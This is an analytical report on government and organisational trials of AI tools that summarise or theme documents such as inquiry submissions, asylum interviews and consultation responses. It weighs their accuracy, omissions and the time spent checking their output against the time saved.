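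The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, held an early trial in January and February 2024. Amazon Web Services conducted it using Llama2-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. ASIC staff and the model each summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The summaries were meant to cover mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation.

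Five other assessors at ASIC read the originals and then scored summaries marked only "A" and "B" (Landymore, *Government Test Finds That AI Wildly Underperforms Compared to Human Employees*). The trial report, quoted at length in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI* (Johnson, 2024), gives the staff summaries 61 points out of 75 (81%) and the model's 35 (47%). *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) lists three of the scores that made up those totals. The last row of the table shows the points left after subtracting those three scores from the totals.

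| Criterion | Staff | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 12 out of 15 | 10 out of 15 |
| Mentions of ASIC, with context | 15 out of 15 | 5 out of 15 |
| Recommendations on conflicts of interest | 8 out of 15 | 5 out of 15 |
| All other criteria | 26 out of 30 | 15 out of 30 |

The model wrote almost as coherently as the staff but was much worse at reporting what the submissions said about ASIC. The assessors' comments, which interest.co.nz reproduces in *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*, describe several familiar kinds of error. In one case the staff summary said only that there were no references to ASIC, while the model added analysis that was not in the document. Another of its summaries opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement. It also listed recommendations from an attachment as if they were the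 submission's own.

ASIC's chair told senators that the summaries were bland but not misleading. However, the draft trial report describes some of them as misleading, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). Three of the five assessors later said they had suspected that AI was involved, so the trial was not completely blind.

Five documents are enough to suggest that staff beat this model at this task. If the two were equally good, staff would win on all five only one time in 32. But the published totals don't show how many of the five they won, and one unusual submission could greatly change the size of the gap. The team also spent only a week adjusting the model and its instructions. Llama 2 is now more than three years old, and its low score is almost no evidence of how the leading models of December 2026 would do. The staff missed things too,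 scoring 8 out of 15 for recommendations.

### Asylum interviews and country information

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tried two tools in 2024. One summarises the transcript of an asylum seeker's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the ministry's notes on asylum seekers' home countries and summarises the relevant parts. The table gives the results from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

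| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies | 26 | 39 |
| Evidence on accuracy | Specialists rejected 9% of summaries | 79% of those surveyed were confident in it |
| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

Specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions, but that finding applies only to summaries that passed this check.

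The time saved has the same limitation. The tool saved 23 minutes, or 32% of the usual time, so reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without it and 49 with it. If the rejected summaries saved nothing, the average saving falls to about 21 minutes for each summary produced. The evaluation doesn't report how long the specialists spent comparing each summary with its transcript. If they needed more than 21 minutes, the ministry as a whole lost time.

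Critics often quote the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the interview summaries. That is six of the 26 people who replied, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 42%. Fewer than half of the users replied, and they may not be typical. Byline Times (2025) cites a report by another outlet, Context, that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. The published evaluation does not include this figure.

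One cause of doubt was that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left this out to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said the summaries therefore saved them little time.

*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the errors were spread across nationalities, languages and levels of case complexity. This is a serious gap because an average of 9% could hide a much higher rate for, say, long interviews held through an interpreter. The Home Office accepts that its pilots were too small to test for differences between all groups.

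Asked in April 2026 about error rates, the minister Alex Norris gave the same 9% and 23% in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the interview tool came into use that month, and that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked failed. That failure rate of 22% is more than twice the rate in the pilot. But the Home Office has not published its marking form, so a "failure" may include smaller faults than those that led specialists to withdraw a summary in 2024. According to documents obtained by Open Rights Group, both tools are built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

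The evidence on the policy-search tool is weaker because it consists of users' opinions. Users reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, but they may not have noticed omissions. The tool's design reduces this risk, since caseworkers have to open the full note before relying on it.

In both pilots staff logged their own times, and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than a representative set.

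### Letters about planning

English councils have to invite comments on their planning documents and summarise what people send. The University of Liverpool and Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the planning service of two councils, developed PlanAI to write these summaries using OpenAI's models. In early 2025 they compared it with planning officers on three consultations that had drawn 320 submissions in total. The officers took 18.5 hours to summarise them and PlanAI took 16 minutes.

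*The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, a set of answers to common questions by Green, Lord and colleagues, puts the whole job at 65 hours, including logging the submissions and responding to them. A tool that removes almost all of the 18.5 hours of summarising therefore cuts the total by about 28%, which is useful but far less than the comparison with 16 minutes suggests.

The planning service compared the two sets of summaries and found "no noticeable differences" in quality. Green and colleagues give no scores for this comparison. They call it independent, but the service helped develop the tool, and two of its staff are among the five people who wrote the document.

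Greater Cambridge Shared Planning published five pairs of summaries in *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*. In the fourth pair, the officer's summary contains only one complaint, that the draft includes too little about improving the existing hospital. PlanAI's summary omits that complaint and lists criticisms of five other paragraphs. In the first pair, PlanAI expands "SPD" as "Spatial Planning Document" instead of "supplementary planning document".

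The sample doesn't include the original letters, so the officer and PlanAI may have worked from different parts of a long submission. Even so, the sample is hard to reconcile with Green and colleagues' claim that the tool's design makes it impossible to miss key points. A second model in PlanAI compares each summary with the submission and sends it back for revision until the two agree, but this check didn't catch the wrong expansion of "SPD".

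Five more planning authorities then tried the tool. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post by MHCLG Digital, the housing ministry's digital team, reports efficiency gains of around 90%. But some authorities took two to three weeks to redact and format the responses and rerun the tool. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, PlanAI linked some comments to the wrong policies. Some reports on themes initially did not distinguish issues that drew many responses from those that drew only a few. The post advises councils to plan for checking but gives no error rate.

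A related tool in Cambridge summarises a comment as someone submits it and lets that person amend the summary, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). Commenters know what they meant, and their check costs the council almost nothing. But some people will approve a summary without reading it, and the check doesn't cover the report that combines everyone's comments.

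### Sorting responses into themes

Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, sorts consultation responses by theme instead of summarising each one. It first produces a list of themes for each question, and a language model then assigns them to individual responses. The government tested it on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations.

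Six reviewers from the Scottish Government divided the responses between them and corrected the themes that the AI tool Consult had assigned. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) compares the tool's themes with the reviewers' using F1, which SQuAD uses to measure word overlap. If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer decides on A, B and C, F1 is 0.8. The average was 0.76, and reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses.

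People don't agree perfectly on this task either. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers had an F1 of 0.81 and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time. Consult seems to come close to that, but the reviewers in the Scottish trial saw its choices before they made their own. They were likely to leave some doubtful choices unchanged, so 0.76 is probably higher than it would have been if they had worked independently.

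This evaluation is unusual because it counts omissions. Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so more than two-thirds of their corrections were for themes Consult had missed.

Makinson and colleagues say that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which matters more to policymakers than exact counts. But in their figures for the second question, the most common theme changed from A to B. Consult counted A 318 times and B 277 times, while the reviewers counted A 250 times and B 329 times. In four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places in the ranking.

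Consult also rarely flagged responses that didn't fit its list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or only marked a negative comment, but others were for new arguments. The UK government announced in a press release that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reading every response, although they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. A fixed list would then be most likely to miss unusual responses, such as a letter from one organisation that has found a legal flaw in the proposal.

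Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check a response. Agreeing on the list of themes beforehand was much harder and took several rounds. Makinson and colleagues concluded that this process would not be sustainable in future consultations, but they did not report how many hours it took.

### Reading everything, and writing for donors

In an Australian government consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings, staff used AI summaries but still read every submission. The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, records that they checked the summaries against the originals and compared them with an analysis done without AI. It reports that the AI helped staff find themes more efficiently, but that there were software problems and unpredictable costs. It gives no hours, error counts or model name. When staff read every document and check every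 output, any saving has to come from sorting and drafting.

In a comparison published in May 2026, CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot a harder writing task. Each assistant summarised six evaluations and reports for four different donors, producing 24 summaries. A team member scored the summaries for accuracy, specificity, clarity and how well they suited the donor.

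Claude's summaries scored highest overall and on accuracy, while Copilot's were the most specific. ChatGPT's were the clearest but scored lowest overall, and a third of them needed substantial revision because they were superficial or barely addressed the donor's interests. As in the Australian trial, how well a summary was written was a poor guide to the quality of its content. All three assistants scored lower on detailed country studies than on other evaluations and strategic reviews.

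The ranking depends on one person's scores and one set of instructions, and CGIAR doesn't name the model versions. The summaries also had two aims that can conflict, since a summary that suits a donor interested in nutrition may give nutrition more weight than the original study does.

### How old the models are

Government trials of the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find, partly because evaluations come out slowly. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), an evaluation of an AI assistant for civil servants, appeared in September 2026, eighteen months after the trial ended.

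In a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, also published that month, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations texts using four ways of working with models (Leam, 2026, *AI archetypes for policy analysis*). The methods ranged from working in a chat window to running a whole archive through a model automatically. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing between them, because each balances speed, cost, depth and oversight differently.

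Newer models should make fewer errors than those in the published trials. The time needed to check their summaries depends less on the model, because someone still has to compare each summary with the source.

### The cost of checking

Most of these trials measured time more precisely than accuracy, and few counted omissions.

| Trial | Time | Accuracy | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | No figures | Scores from five assessors | Described in comments |
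| Home Office, interviews | Staff logs | 9% rejected by specialists | Counted together with inaccuracies |
| Home Office, policy search | Staff logs | Users' opinions | Not counted |
| PlanAI | 16 minutes against 18.5 hours | Planners' judgement, without scores | Not counted |
| Consult | 23 seconds per check | F1 of 0.76 | 1,671 themes added |
| Australian AI consultation | No figures | No figures | No figures |
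| CGIAR | No figures | Scores from one person | Not counted |

A simple calculation shows how checking can use up the time saved. Let h be the time needed to summarise a document by hand, a the time needed to produce the AI summary, c the time needed to check it, and r the share of AI summaries that staff have to replace by hand. The average saving per document is then

h(1 − r) − a − c.

For PlanAI, h was about 3.5 minutes and a was about three seconds. If r is 9%, as in the Home Office pilot, the saving disappears once a check takes more than about 3.1 minutes. Many people need that long just to read a letter of 700 or 800 words.

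Preparation adds a fixed amount of time. If two weeks of preparation meant one person working full time, or about 74 hours, a council would need roughly 1,300 submissions like Cambridge's to save that much time, even if nobody checked the AI's output. Part of that preparation may be necessary without AI, and later consultations should need less preparation.

Checking a summary adds less work when staff have to read the original anyway. Cambridge's planners still read each submission when they respond to it, so they can spot a bad summary then. References to the source also help, because a checker can go straight to the relevant page instead of searching a 50-page transcript.

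Another way to save time is to check only a sample of the summaries, which gives an estimate of the error rate but leaves errors in the rest uncorrected. A few wrong labels may not change the overall picture in a consultation with thousands of responses, but a wrong summary in an asylum case affects a person's claim, however low the average error rate is.

Long documents take so long to summarise by hand that using an AI tool leaves more time for checking the summary. Columbia Journalism Review's *I tested how well AI tools work for journalism* compared four AI tools on transcripts from local government. People took three to four hours to write each summary, and the tools took about a minute. Less than 1% of the facts in ChatGPT-4o's summaries were wrong or invented, but every tool did worse than people at writing accurate long summaries.

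The official with a ninety-page paper is in a similar position. Reading its 36,000 words at 240 words a minute takes two and a half hours. Spending half an hour checking the summary's main claims against the pages it cites would save two hours, but it would not show what the summary left out.
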